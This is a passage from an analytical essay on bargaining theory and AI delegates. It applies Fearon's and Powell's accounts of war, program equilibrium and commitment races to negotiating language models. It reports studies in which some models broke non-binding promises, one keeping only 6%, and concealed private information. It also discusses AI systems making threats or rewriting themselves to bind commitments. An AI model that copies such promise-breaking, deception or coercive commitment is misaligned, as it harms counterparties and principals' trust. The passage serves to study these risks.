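- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

The theorem shows that no procedure can meet all four conditions. Each side must gain enough from telling the truth to have no reason to lie, and these gains can add up to more than the trade creates. Suppose the two values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The best procedure that meets the last three conditions completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, so it misses every trade with a smaller gain.

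*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites the theorem as background to its finding that even the strongest agents missed some of the gains from trade. The theorem gives reason to expect some loss, but it does not show how much of that loss better agents could have avoided.

A dispute that could end in war differs from a trade. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, point out that war is always costly, so both sides know that some settlement would be better. But no court can enforce an agreement between states, and either side can turn to force at any time. Fey and Ramsay wanted results that would hold for every possible bargaining procedure, so they used the revelation principle, which states that any equilibrium outcome of a procedure can also come from one in which both sides report their private information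 and have no reason to lie.

They found that some procedures never lead to war if the sides are uncertain only about each other's costs of fighting. In the dispute over the prize, a rule that always splits it evenly would prevent a fight, because A and both types of B prefer 50 to fighting. The 40% risk of a fight therefore comes from A's ability to make a take-it-or-leave-it demand. A faithful delegate has no reason to give up that ability, because the even split would give A 16 less on average.

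Hidden strength is harder to deal with. Suppose each side's army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only its owner knows which. Evenly matched armies each win half the time, and a strong army beats a weak one 90% of the time. A side with a strong army therefore has a 70% chance of winning. If each side loses 5 by fighting, whoever wins, the strong side expects 65 from a fight and will not accept a settlement that gives it less on average.

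A procedure that always kept the peace would have to give a weak side as much on average as a strong one, or the weak side would claim to be strong. Each side would therefore need, on average, at least the 65 that a strong side expects from fighting, but there is only 100 to divide. The delegates cannot remove the risk of war here, however skilled they are. If fighting instead took 20 from each side, win or lose, a strong side would expect only 50 from it, and an even split would keep the peace.

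Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that when the sides are uncertain about relative strength and the costs of war are low, every procedure with voluntary agreements leaves some chance of war. They also show that an outside party can prevent war with a subsidy. In the example with a cost of 5, an extra 30 paid on condition of peace would be enough to give each side 65. Inspection would also help, because once both sides know how strong the armies are, there is always a split that both prefer to fighting.

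These results assume that negotiators respond correctly to incentives, which language models don't always do. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two models in a sealed-bid auction whose rules make it optimal to bid one's true value. One model did so in all 30 of its trials. The other, also given 30 trials, bid close to its true value but matched it exactly only 3.3% of the time. The allocation was still efficient in every trial.

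### Language models with private information

A negotiation can fail because the negotiators lack skill or because hidden information would have prevented anyone from reaching a deal. One way to distinguish these causes is to compare real negotiators with ideal ones that face the same uncertainty. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) makes this comparison for a supply chain. A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer resells them for 60. The buyer knows whether it faces high demand, averaging 80 units, or low demand, averaging 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both get nothing if they fail.

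Liang and Xu told the models the rules and payoffs but not how to bargain. Their benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which both sides act optimally on their beliefs and update them correctly from each other's offers. The full study included 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The main comparison used 2,160 of these, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

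| Negotiators | Agreement | Share of possible surplus | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 |
| Mid-tier models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 |
| Baseline models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 95.4% | 2.98 |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |

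Ideal negotiators always reach agreement in this setting, since both types of buyer can profit from a deal. The 1.1% of negotiations that broke down therefore failed through lack of skill. Lack of skill also caused nearly all the lost surplus, 4.56 percentage points in total. Poor terms in otherwise sensible contracts accounted for 2.89 points, failed deals for 1.11, and contracts that lost money for one side for 0.56. Baseline models signed such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations despite instructions to refuse them, while flagship models never did.

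Hidden information makes a small loss from delay unavoidable, because even an ideal seller that makes the first offer sometimes needs another round to find out which type of buyer it faces. When Liang and Xu reduced the value of later agreements, ideal negotiators would still have kept 96.4% of the surplus, but the models kept only 66.2%. Of the 33.8 points the models lost, 3.6 were therefore unavoidable and 30.2 came from how they bargained. Liang and Xu treat these discounts as a stress test, and AI systems could lose much less from a few extra rounds in practice.

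The models also showed signs of concealing high demand, which a buyer has reason to do so that the seller asks for less. Liang and Xu classified the models' reasoning and found attempts at this in 13.8% of turns on average for high-demand buyers, compared with 1.3% for low-demand buyers. But the attempts were least common when the buyer was impatient, which is when the theory predicts they should be most common. The models' reasoning seemed to reflect why hiding information could be useful, but not when to do it.

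These high agreement rates may not carry over to disputes in which a delegate can fight. In the supply-chain game, a negotiator whose offer fails gets nothing, while A expects 30 from a fight. This difference alone changes what A's delegate should do. If a refused demand left A with 0, demanding 90 would yield only 54 on average, and a faithful delegate would ask for the safe 55.

Agreement can also hide large losses when a contract has many terms. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested models on 160 tasks in which buyers and sellers had hidden preferences about terms such as delivery speed and lease length. The models often reached agreement but missed trade-offs that would have benefited both sides. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100. The score depends partly on speed, and it compares joint value with that of the best possible contract,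 which the negotiators could have identified for certain only if they had known each other's preferences. A low score therefore may reflect hidden information as well as poor skill.

### What happens when each side knows more

Erdogan and colleagues studied the effect of information more directly by changing how much each side knew while keeping the models and rules the same. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in three settings: two agents exchanging several kinds of goods, a buyer and a seller bargaining over one item, and an auction in which three buyers and three sellers submitted bids simultaneously.

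With the least information, each agent knew nothing private about the others. With partial information, it knew a ranking of the others' values or, when bargaining over one item, whether a profitable price existed. With full information, it knew the exact values and costs. The table shows some of the largest changes between partial and full information when each model dealt with copies of itself.

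| Setting and measure | Model | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of goods, share of possible gains | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange of goods, share of possible gains | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Bargaining with four messages, agreement rate | GPT-5.1 | 70% | 93.3% |
| Bargaining with six messages, agreement rate | Grok 4.7 | 80% | 100% |
| Auction, share of possible gains | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
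| Auction, share of possible gains | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The bargaining results for GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 fit Fearon's account, since both models agreed more often when nothing was hidden. Even with full information, GPT-5.1 failed to agree in 6.7% of negotiations, which hidden values cannot explain. The missing information clearly contributed to the additional failures with partial information, but these are harder to interpret because Erdogan and colleagues did not compare the models with ideal negotiators, who might have failed in some of the same cases.

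Both causes can be present in the same failure, as in the failed sale between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents knew that values and costs were equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 100. Given those beliefs, the best procedure that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows would complete only trades with a gain of at least 20. The gain from this sale would have been 4.2, so that procedure would not have completed it either. But the seller could have saved the sale by accepting the last offer.

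Full information did not always help. In the auctions, it led sellers running on every model to set prices further above their costs, and buyers running on nearly every model to offer less. Many profitable trades then failed because the bids were below the asking prices. Every agent in these auctions knew what the goods were worth, so the losses came from what the agents demanded. Even when full information made agreement more common, it could make the terms more lopsided. Agreements between copies of Grok 4.7 scored 0.89 for balance with partial information but 0.17 with full information, on a scale where 1 is an equal division of the gains. A principal considering disclosure must therefore weigh a lower risk of breakdown against the chance that its rival will use the information to demand more.

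It may be better to give the information to a third party. In a test with four models, Erdogan and colleagues had another copy of the model propose an exchange of goods, which both agents were free to reject. When this mediator knew the exact values, the total gains were close to the maximum. When the agents negotiated directly over the same goods, they did better with partial information than with full information. Mediation resembles conditional disclosure, because the mediator can use private facts to find a bargain without passing them on. However, the mediator was instructed to maximise total gains, while the agents each pursued their own, so its success may have come as much from its goal as from its access to the information.

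## Agreements that neither side can make binding

Suppose A and B have disclosed everything, so that each knows the other's strength, patience and expected losses from fighting. They may still fight if neither can rely on the other to keep an agreement. This lack of any means to make a promise binding is called commitment inability. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) separated it from hidden information by studying disputes in which both sides know everything relevant. He did so partly because hidden information seemed a poor explanation for the war in 1939. If uncertainty about Hitler's aims had caused it, better information should have led Britain to offer him enough to keep the peace. Instead, as Britain learned more, it became more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy.

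Clifton illustrates commitment inability with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a rival whose power is growing, and a prize that the two sides cannot divide.

### When breaking the agreement pays

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both delegates would sign a contract that gave each principal a payoff of 99. Without one, each delegate does better by defecting, and both principals end up with 1. If the same two sides meet many times, the threat of later punishment can sometimes replace a contract. Fearon points out that this threat fails when the betrayed side may not survive to carry it out. He gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

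The same problem can arise over the prize worth 100 if striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A and B have agreed on an even split, but whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.8. An attacker expects 80 − 20 = 60, which is more than the 50 it would get by keeping the agreement. A split would have to give each side at least 60 to prevent an attack, but there is only 100 to divide. Both sides would prefer the even split to a fight, but neither can trust the other to keep to it.

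A smaller advantage leaves some agreements intact. If the attacker won with probability 0.65, it would expect 45, so any split that gave each side more than 45 would hold without an enforcer. In general, no split holds by itself when

(*p*<sub>first</sub> − *p*<sub>second</sub>) × *V* > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

where *p*<sub>first</sub> is A's chance of winning if A attacks first and *p*<sub>second</sub> is its chance if B does.

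Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but even they did not reason this way, and they had already lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of workable agreements and so make other causes of war more dangerous. In the example, an attacker's advantage of 0.65 narrows the range of A's possible share from 30–70 to 45–55. A delegate that misjudges its opponent's costs then has much less room for error.

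### A rival that is growing stronger

Clifton calls an attack on a rising rival "preemptive", but Fearon calls it "preventive" and reserves "preemptive" for attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first. Fearon considers preventive motives more common.

Suppose 10 units of the prize are available today and the other 90 tomorrow. A would win a fight today with probability 0.5, but B is growing stronger, so A's chance will fall to 0.1 tomorrow. A fight today would decide who gets both parts, and each side would lose 20 units by fighting. If there is no fight today, B will name its terms tomorrow, and A can accept them or fight over the remaining 90.

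If A attacks today, it expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30. If it waits, the most B can give it today is 10. Tomorrow A would expect 0.1 × 90 − 20 = −11 from a fight, so it would accept nothing rather than fight, and B would keep the whole 90.

| What A does | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks today | 30 on average | 30 on average |
| Waits without a binding promise | At most 10 | At least 90 |
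| Waits with a binding promise of 40 | 40 | 60 |

A's faithful delegate attacks. This is bad for B too, which would willingly hand over 10 today and promise another 30 for tomorrow. But tomorrow B will gain 30 by breaking the promise, and A will be too weak to stop it. B's delegate may be sincere when it makes the offer, but if it serves B as faithfully tomorrow as it does today, it will break the promise, and A's delegate has to plan for that.

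As Fearon stresses, the declining side, here A, attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it fears a later attack by B. This can happen even if A is not mistaken about anything and B is not unusually greedy. If A's chance of winning stayed at 0.5, A would expect 25 from a fight tomorrow, and B would have to offer it that much. Waiting could then be worth 35, and A would have no reason to attack.

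B could therefore prevent the fight by limiting its growth, if A could rely on the limit. A would wait if its chance of winning tomorrow were still at least about 44%. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give up some of its new strength to prevent a fight.

It would also work if A could bind itself today to fight tomorrow unless it received 25. B would hand over the 25, because that would leave it with 65, while fighting would give it an expected 0.9 × 90 − 20 = 61. A could then get up to 35 by waiting. Without a way to bind itself, A cannot make the threat believable, because fighting tomorrow would leave it worse off than giving in.

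Powell gives a more general condition for a fight. Let *M* stand for what a side can secure by force, and suppose that payoffs tomorrow count as much as payoffs today. When B is the rising side, bargaining must break down if

*M*<sub>B</sub>(tomorrow) − *M*<sub>B</sub>(today) > *V* − [*M*<sub>A</sub>(today) + *M*<sub>B</sub>(today)]

The left side measures how much B's power grows. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value left after each side receives what it could secure by fighting today. In the example, B's power grows by 61 − 30 = 31, which is less than the surplus of 40, so some bargaining procedures could avoid a fight. The fight happens here because B dictates the terms tomorrow. If A could dictate them, it could demand almost 29 and would prefer to wait.

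This solution fails when fighting does less damage. If each side lost 10 from a fight instead of 20, the surplus would fall to 20 while B's power still grew by 31. A would expect 40 from attacking, but B could not credibly leave A more than 29 in total, whoever set the terms.

Powell shows that the same condition explains fights over things that are themselves sources of power. Even a small concession can be unacceptable if it leaves the side making it weaker in every later dispute. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon argues that Finland refused partly because it feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more.

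*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the race for AI and argues that commitment problems, even more than private information, contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The argument is plausible if a lead in AI would shift power quickly, but such a shift may not be enough by itself to cause war. Fearon thinks that fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but he finds it hard to argue that this fear alone caused it.

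### A prize that cannot be divided

Some disputes are over something that can't be divided, as in Clifton's example of two countries that both claim a holy site. Fearon treated indivisibility as a separate explanation for war, though a less convincing one, since states can usually add side payments or take turns. Powell argued that indivisibility is another commitment problem.

He reasons that war is already a lottery, and that fighting it harms both sides. A coin toss would give A and B the same chances without the harm, so both would prefer it to war even though nobody can divide the prize.

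If B loses the toss, it gets nothing, but it can still expect 30 from a fight. A faithful delegate in B's position would therefore attack, reducing A's expected payoff from 100 to 30. Both delegates can foresee this, so the toss cannot resolve the dispute. The loser would accept the result voluntarily only if fighting cost it at least 50. Powell compares the toss to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial but is of little use if the loser can go to court afterwards.

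A side payment can help if the winner can hand over something worth more than 30 as it takes the prize. The loser would then have no reason to fight, and nobody would have to rely on a promise.

### Programs that can read each other

AI delegates may be able to make promises in a way that people and states cannot, because a delegate is a program that another program can read. A delegate can then adopt the rule of cooperating if and only if it can verify that the other side will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that a player can then choose such a rule as its strategy.

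Tennenholtz formalized this idea in 2004 as program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a version in which each side submits a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program takes the other's code as input and returns a decision to cooperate or defect. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither side could do better by submitting a different program.

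The simplest cooperative solution works as follows.

1. A and B both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect."
2. Each program compares the two pieces of code, finds that they match, and cooperates. Each principal gets 99.
3. A considers submitting a program that always defects, in the hope of getting 100. B's program would see the difference and defect as well, leaving A with 1.
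4. Any other change to A's program would have the same effect on B's, so A could never get more than 1 by making it. B faces the same choice, and neither has a reason to switch.

If the programs were opaque, neither side's decision could depend on what the other had submitted. Each would gain by replacing a cooperative program with one that defects, and both would end up with 1. The only change is that neither program can read the other, since the payoffs are the same in both cases.

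*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds this solution in four earlier works, the first by McAfee in 1984. The solution is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the code would make the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs. Delegates from two different developers would never match exactly.

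A more flexible program could simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead describes a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that two such programs will cooperate with each other, although their reasoning may look just as circular. Take the claim that both programs cooperate. If this claim were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the claim would be true. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true" can also prove the claim itself. The proof therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate. They do not need identical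 code, and neither will cooperate with an opponent that defects.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* notes that any equilibrium of the original game remains one in the program game, because each side can submit a program that ignores its opponent and always takes the same action. Two programs that always defect are therefore in equilibrium.

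Modern AI systems also differ greatly from these short programs, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a set of rules. In 2022, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* identified only one published study of machine learning in program equilibrium, and that study fixed most of the program's structure in advance.

Promises about the future are also difficult to make binding. In the dispute with a growing rival, A would have to verify that B's delegate will hand over 30 tomorrow, and also that B cannot replace or overrule it overnight. If the delegate always follows B's latest wishes, A cannot rely on its promise unless B cares about keeping its word, because tomorrow B will want to keep the 30.

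### A design mistake that makes fighting correct

An early design choice can leave an AI system unable to make binding promises, for example because the system is too opaque for others to verify or cannot check what others offer. Clifton and colleagues count this among the routes to conflict that the system's principals would not endorse.

Suppose A and B both deploy opaque delegates because these are quicker to build. Two years later, B's power is about to grow, and B's delegate offers A a total of 40 to keep the peace. A's delegate cannot check that B will still pay once its power has grown, so it attacks with A's approval. An auditor who reviewed every decision from the day of the offer onwards would find no mistake, because the mistake was choosing opaque delegates two years earlier.

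Whether the principals would have rejected the design on reflection depends on how much they would have had to give up for the alternative. With delegates that could make and check binding promises, A would have received 40 instead of 30 in this dispute, and B 60 instead of 30. Giving up 2 each for these delegates would have been worthwhile for A if the chance of such a dispute was above 20%, and for B if it was above about 7%. If both knew that the chance was much lower, they might reasonably have endorsed the risk of a fight.

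Redesigning the delegates later may not be practical. Clifton suggests that building a more transparent successor could be slow and difficult, so an AI that tried it would fall behind its rivals at a critical time. He expects this pressure to be greatest early, while several AI systems are gaining power at once. AI systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves, inspect one another or foresee disputes. In that case, the people who choose the original design would have to anticipate the problem for them.

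Clifton also considers the possibility that some AI systems will be too complex for anyone to verify, however much effort goes into their design. A conflict between two such systems could be just as destructive, but it would be harder to blame on a design choice, since no better design was available.

Improving an AI's ability to make commitments does not always reduce conflict. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could encourage an AI to make threats more often, and that carrying out those threats could cause greater losses overall. Two sides can also bind themselves to incompatible demands. A principal that wants its delegate to be able to promise peace may therefore also want to limit what else the delegate can commit to.

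### Contracts that language models write themselves

Delegates that cannot read each other can still rely on an outside enforcer. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps with a game called CT-Bench. Two language models cross a board of 16 red, blue and green squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has 2 green. A model that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left; otherwise it scores nothing. Each model's instructions were to be selfish and to cooperate only if it would benefit.

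In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep these promises. A player can accept help, reach the goal and then refuse to return the favour. Wyse and colleagues compared this version with three others in which the players had up to eight turns to negotiate a binding contract before play began.

- In a *code-like trading contract*, the players agreed which squares each would pay for. Another language model, acting as judge, turned their agreement into structured data, which both had to approve. The game then transferred the chips automatically, and a player that could not supply a promised chip immediately scored 0.
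- In a *natural-language trading contract*, the judge reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move. If it did, the game transferred the chip.
- In a *points contract*, each player could promise to give the other up to 20 of its own points if it reached the goal, and the game transferred the points at the end.

Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards.

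| Contract | Both players reached the goal | Share of maximum joint score | Non-binding promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% | 32% |
| Code-like trading | 79% | 89% | 29% |
| Natural-language trading | 57% | 75% | 33% |
| Points | 62% | 78% | 30% |

Code-like contracts clearly helped, but they did not make the models much more trustworthy. The models still broke 29% of their non-binding promises, though they made 38% fewer such promises because the contract already covered some of the moves they needed.

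The effect also varied widely between models. With code-like contracts, the share of games in which both players reached the goal rose from 43% to 76% for GPT-4.1 and from 26% to 68% for Qwen-3-30B. It hardly changed for Llama Maverick, whose share was already 95% without a contract. Most models played each board only once under each condition, so small differences mean little.

The poor results for natural-language contracts seem to have come from players thinking that an incomplete agreement meant they needed no more help. On boards where each player needed the other's help, natural-language and code-like trading contracts covered about the same number of squares, and neither usually covered enough. Players with natural-language contracts then proposed fewer than half as many further trades as players with code-like contracts. When they refused a trade, they cited the contract as a reason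 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with code-like contracts. Careless enforcement does not seem to be the cause. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among the 1,155 contract moves that the judge approved, although this figure does not cover moves that it wrongly rejected.

A smaller experiment with different models shows the commitment problem more directly. GPT-4.1 played Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other's help. When Qwen-3-30B moved first without a contract, GPT-4.1 kept 79% of its promises and Qwen-3-30B kept 6%. Qwen-3-30B used the help to reach the goal and then stopped cooperating, much as B would keep the whole 90 once it was stronger. GPT-4.1 scored 3.2 on average and Qwen-3-30B scored 51.5. With a code-like contract, their scores rose to 48.5 and 65.2, so even Qwen-3-30B, which had broken most of its promises, did better.

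These gains depended on an enforcer that neither player could resist. The game held the chips and moved them itself, and no player could attack its rival or ignore a ruling. Two firms might get similar enforcement from a court or an escrow service, but Fearon's states have no higher authority to provide it. The benchmark therefore measures how well models use agreements that a third party enforces, and it doesn't test whether delegates could make agreements binding on their own.

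Contracts also did little for players that could reach the goal alone. On half of the boards, only one player could do so. Code-like contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. On only 6% of these boards, both players did better than they could have without interacting. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed contracts that would have benefited both players, and often settled for an equal exchange of squares instead. A faithful delegate for the stronger player would have had little reason to sign many of these contracts, even with perfect enforcement.

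## Demands fixed before either side knows the other's

A delegate that can bind itself to a contract both sides have accepted can also bind itself to a demand the other side has not yet heard. If both delegates do this, they may end up with incompatible commitments, which are binding demands, made before either side knows the other's, that cannot all be met. The ability to make binding promises could have prevented the attack on the growing rival, but it also makes this other kind of fight possible.

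### Winning by giving up a choice

Delegates can win a larger share by binding themselves. In the dispute over the prize worth 100, both sides prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30 to a fight. Suppose A insists on 60. B knows that A would rather take 50 than fight, so B has no reason to give in, and A knows the same about B. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that logic alone does not settle where in the range the two sides will end up, because at every point at least one of them would have been willing to retreat further. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself," because one side can settle the split by visibly and irreversibly giving up its freedom to retreat.

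He gives the example of a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller will not believe him if he merely says that $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. $16,000 is now really his limit, so the seller can only accept it or keep the house.

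A's delegate can do the same. If it binds itself to fight unless it gets 60, and B's delegate can verify this, B must choose between accepting 40 and fighting for an expected 30, so it accepts 40. A gains 10 over an even split without becoming stronger or hiding anything.

Schelling also described how the tactic can fail. The seller could pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the seller cannot see or understand the commitment, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. Both sides may also use the tactic at once. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats a certain oath as binding, so that the first firm offer wins. If people there bargain by letter and the oath takes effect on signing, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. They then cannot make a sale, even though both would have gained from one.

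His real examples include union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks, so that they could not accept a low offer even if they wanted to. He cautioned that an observer can seldom tell whether negotiators use the tactic deliberately. In a later recollection, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he wrote that he had seen the idea at work throughout five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. This is an experienced negotiator's testimony, but it does not show how often the two sides make incompatible commitments.

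### The demand game

Suppose each delegate must commit to demanding either 60 or 40 before learning the other's choice. Two demands of 60 add up to more than the prize, so the delegates fight. Two demands of 40 leave 20 unclaimed, which the delegates share equally. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 30, 30 | 60, 40 |
| **A demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

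Let *q* be the chance, in the view of A's delegate, that B will demand 60. A's delegate then expects

- 30*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 − 30*q* from demanding 60
- 40*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 − 10*q* from demanding 40

If *q* is 0.3, demanding 60 is worth 51 and demanding 40 is worth 47, so a faithful delegate demands 60. Both demands are worth 45 when *q* is 0.5. Above that, demanding 40 is better. At 0.7, for example, demanding 40 is worth 43 and demanding 60 is worth 39.

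Now suppose B's delegate also gives its opponent a 0.3 chance of demanding 60. Both demand 60, both principals get an average of 30, and both would have preferred an even split. Each delegate calculated correctly and obeyed its principal, but its belief about the other turned out to be wrong. Clifton classes this as miscoordination, in which peaceful solutions are available but the agents fail to settle on the same one. It can happen even if each side knows the other's strength and can make any agreement binding.

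Better predictions do not remove the problem. If A's delegate predicts that B's will demand 60, it should demand 40. But B's delegate can reason in the same way, and if both demand 40, either would have done better by demanding 60. The game has two equilibria in which one side demands 60 and the other 40, and nothing in the rules favours one over the other. In a third equilibrium, each side demands 60 with probability 0.5. Both sides' beliefs are correct in this equilibrium, yet they fight a quarter of the time and average only 45 each.

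Delegates can clash even when they can read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. Each principal gets a payoff of 3 from its own favourite slot and 1 from the other's favourite, and both get 0 if the assistants choose different slots. Each side submits a program without knowing the other's. A stubborn program always chooses its own principal's favourite slot. A flexible program reads its opponent's code and accepts the other side's slot if the opponent is the stubborn program. Otherwise, it chooses its own principal's favourite.

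Suppose each side expects to meet one of these two programs. The stubborn program gets 3 against a flexible opponent and 0 against a stubborn one. A program that always yields gets 1 against either. The stubborn program is therefore the best choice if the chance of a flexible opponent is above one third. If both sides believe the chance is that high and submit stubborn programs, both get 0. This happens even if each program can read the other perfectly, because neither was written to change its choice.

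Clifton concludes that better ways to disclose information and prove commitments cannot fully solve the problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit while still uncertain about what others will commit to.

### Why thinking longer can look like a disadvantage

In the demand game, both delegates choose at a fixed moment. In practice, they can also choose how early to commit. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this choice can lead agents to commit as soon as possible, before they know enough to commit wisely.

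His argument concerns consequentialists, which he defines as agents that choose actions entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent does not care whether a rival acted maliciously in creating the options it now faces. It will make a threat if it expects the victim to give in without retaliating, and it will give in to a credible threat unless it has enough reason to protect its reputation. An agent that commits early can therefore control one that commits later. An aligned delegate is a consequentialist in this sense if its principal cares only about the payoff from the dispute at hand.

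Kokotajlo illustrates the advantage of committing first with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other must now swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

Whether an agent is first in this sense depends on what it has learned about its rival by the time it commits, not on clock time. A delegate that deduces that its rival has committed to 60 is in the same weak position as one that is told. Schelling similarly observed that the other side's commitment cannot deter a negotiator who is known to be out of reach.

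In the demand game, knowing more can leave a side worse off. Suppose A's delegate still gives B a 0.3 chance of demanding 60, but can learn B's demand before choosing its own. If B's choice does not depend on whether A looks, A's delegate will demand 40 in 30% of cases and 60 in the rest, for an expected payoff of 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54. That is 3 more than it could expect from committing immediately. But if B's delegate knows that A's will look first and then respond sensibly, it will commit to 60, and A will get 40, which is 11 less than A could expect from committing immediately. A loses because B can exploit its willingness to respond to the information, not because of the information itself.

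Both delegates may therefore commit early, when they know least. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks readers to imagine how badly this could have gone if she could have made any commitment binding. He worries that an AI could similarly be able to rewrite itself early in its development, before it understands the consequences.

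An AI could also commit itself to a general rule rather than a particular demand. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

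These standards agree in the original dispute over the prize, but they can differ when the sides have different uses for it. Suppose B has no use for more than 50 of the prize, and both sides get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because each then gets two thirds of its best possible result. If A's delegate has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B's to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117. Each delegate would regard the other's demand as bullying, even though neither meant to exploit the other.

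Kokotajlo extends the worry to agents that become "updateless", meaning they follow whatever policy would have looked best before they learned about their situation. He compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent that becomes updateless too early may bind itself in disputes it has never considered.

He did not claim that disastrous commitments were the default outcome. He called his claims strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, but added in 2020 that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

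### Appointing an agent tougher than oneself

A principal can also gain an advantage by appointing a delegate whose goals differ from its own. Economists call this strategic delegation, and John Vickers introduced it to the study of competing firms in 1985. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyses two firms whose owners care only about profit but may pay their managers partly for sales.

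The owners choose the managers' contracts first. Each manager then sees both contracts and decides how much to produce. A manager who earns more by selling more will produce more than the profit-maximising amount. The rival manager expects this to lower the market price and so produces less, which benefits the first manager's owner.

The size of the effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the market price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. The formulas of Fershtman and Judd then give these results:

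| What the managers maximise | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Profit of firms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| Only manager 1 has a sales incentive | 15, 7.5 | 112.5, 56.25 |
| Both have a sales incentive | 12, 12 | 72, 72 |

In the second case, owner 1 does best with a contract that puts a weight of 0.25 on profit and 0.75 on sales. In the third, both owners choose a weight of 0.4 on profit and 0.6 on sales. Each owner would have earned 100 if neither had used a sales incentive, but an owner who gave up the incentive alone would earn only 64. The owners lose from this, but customers benefit from the extra output.

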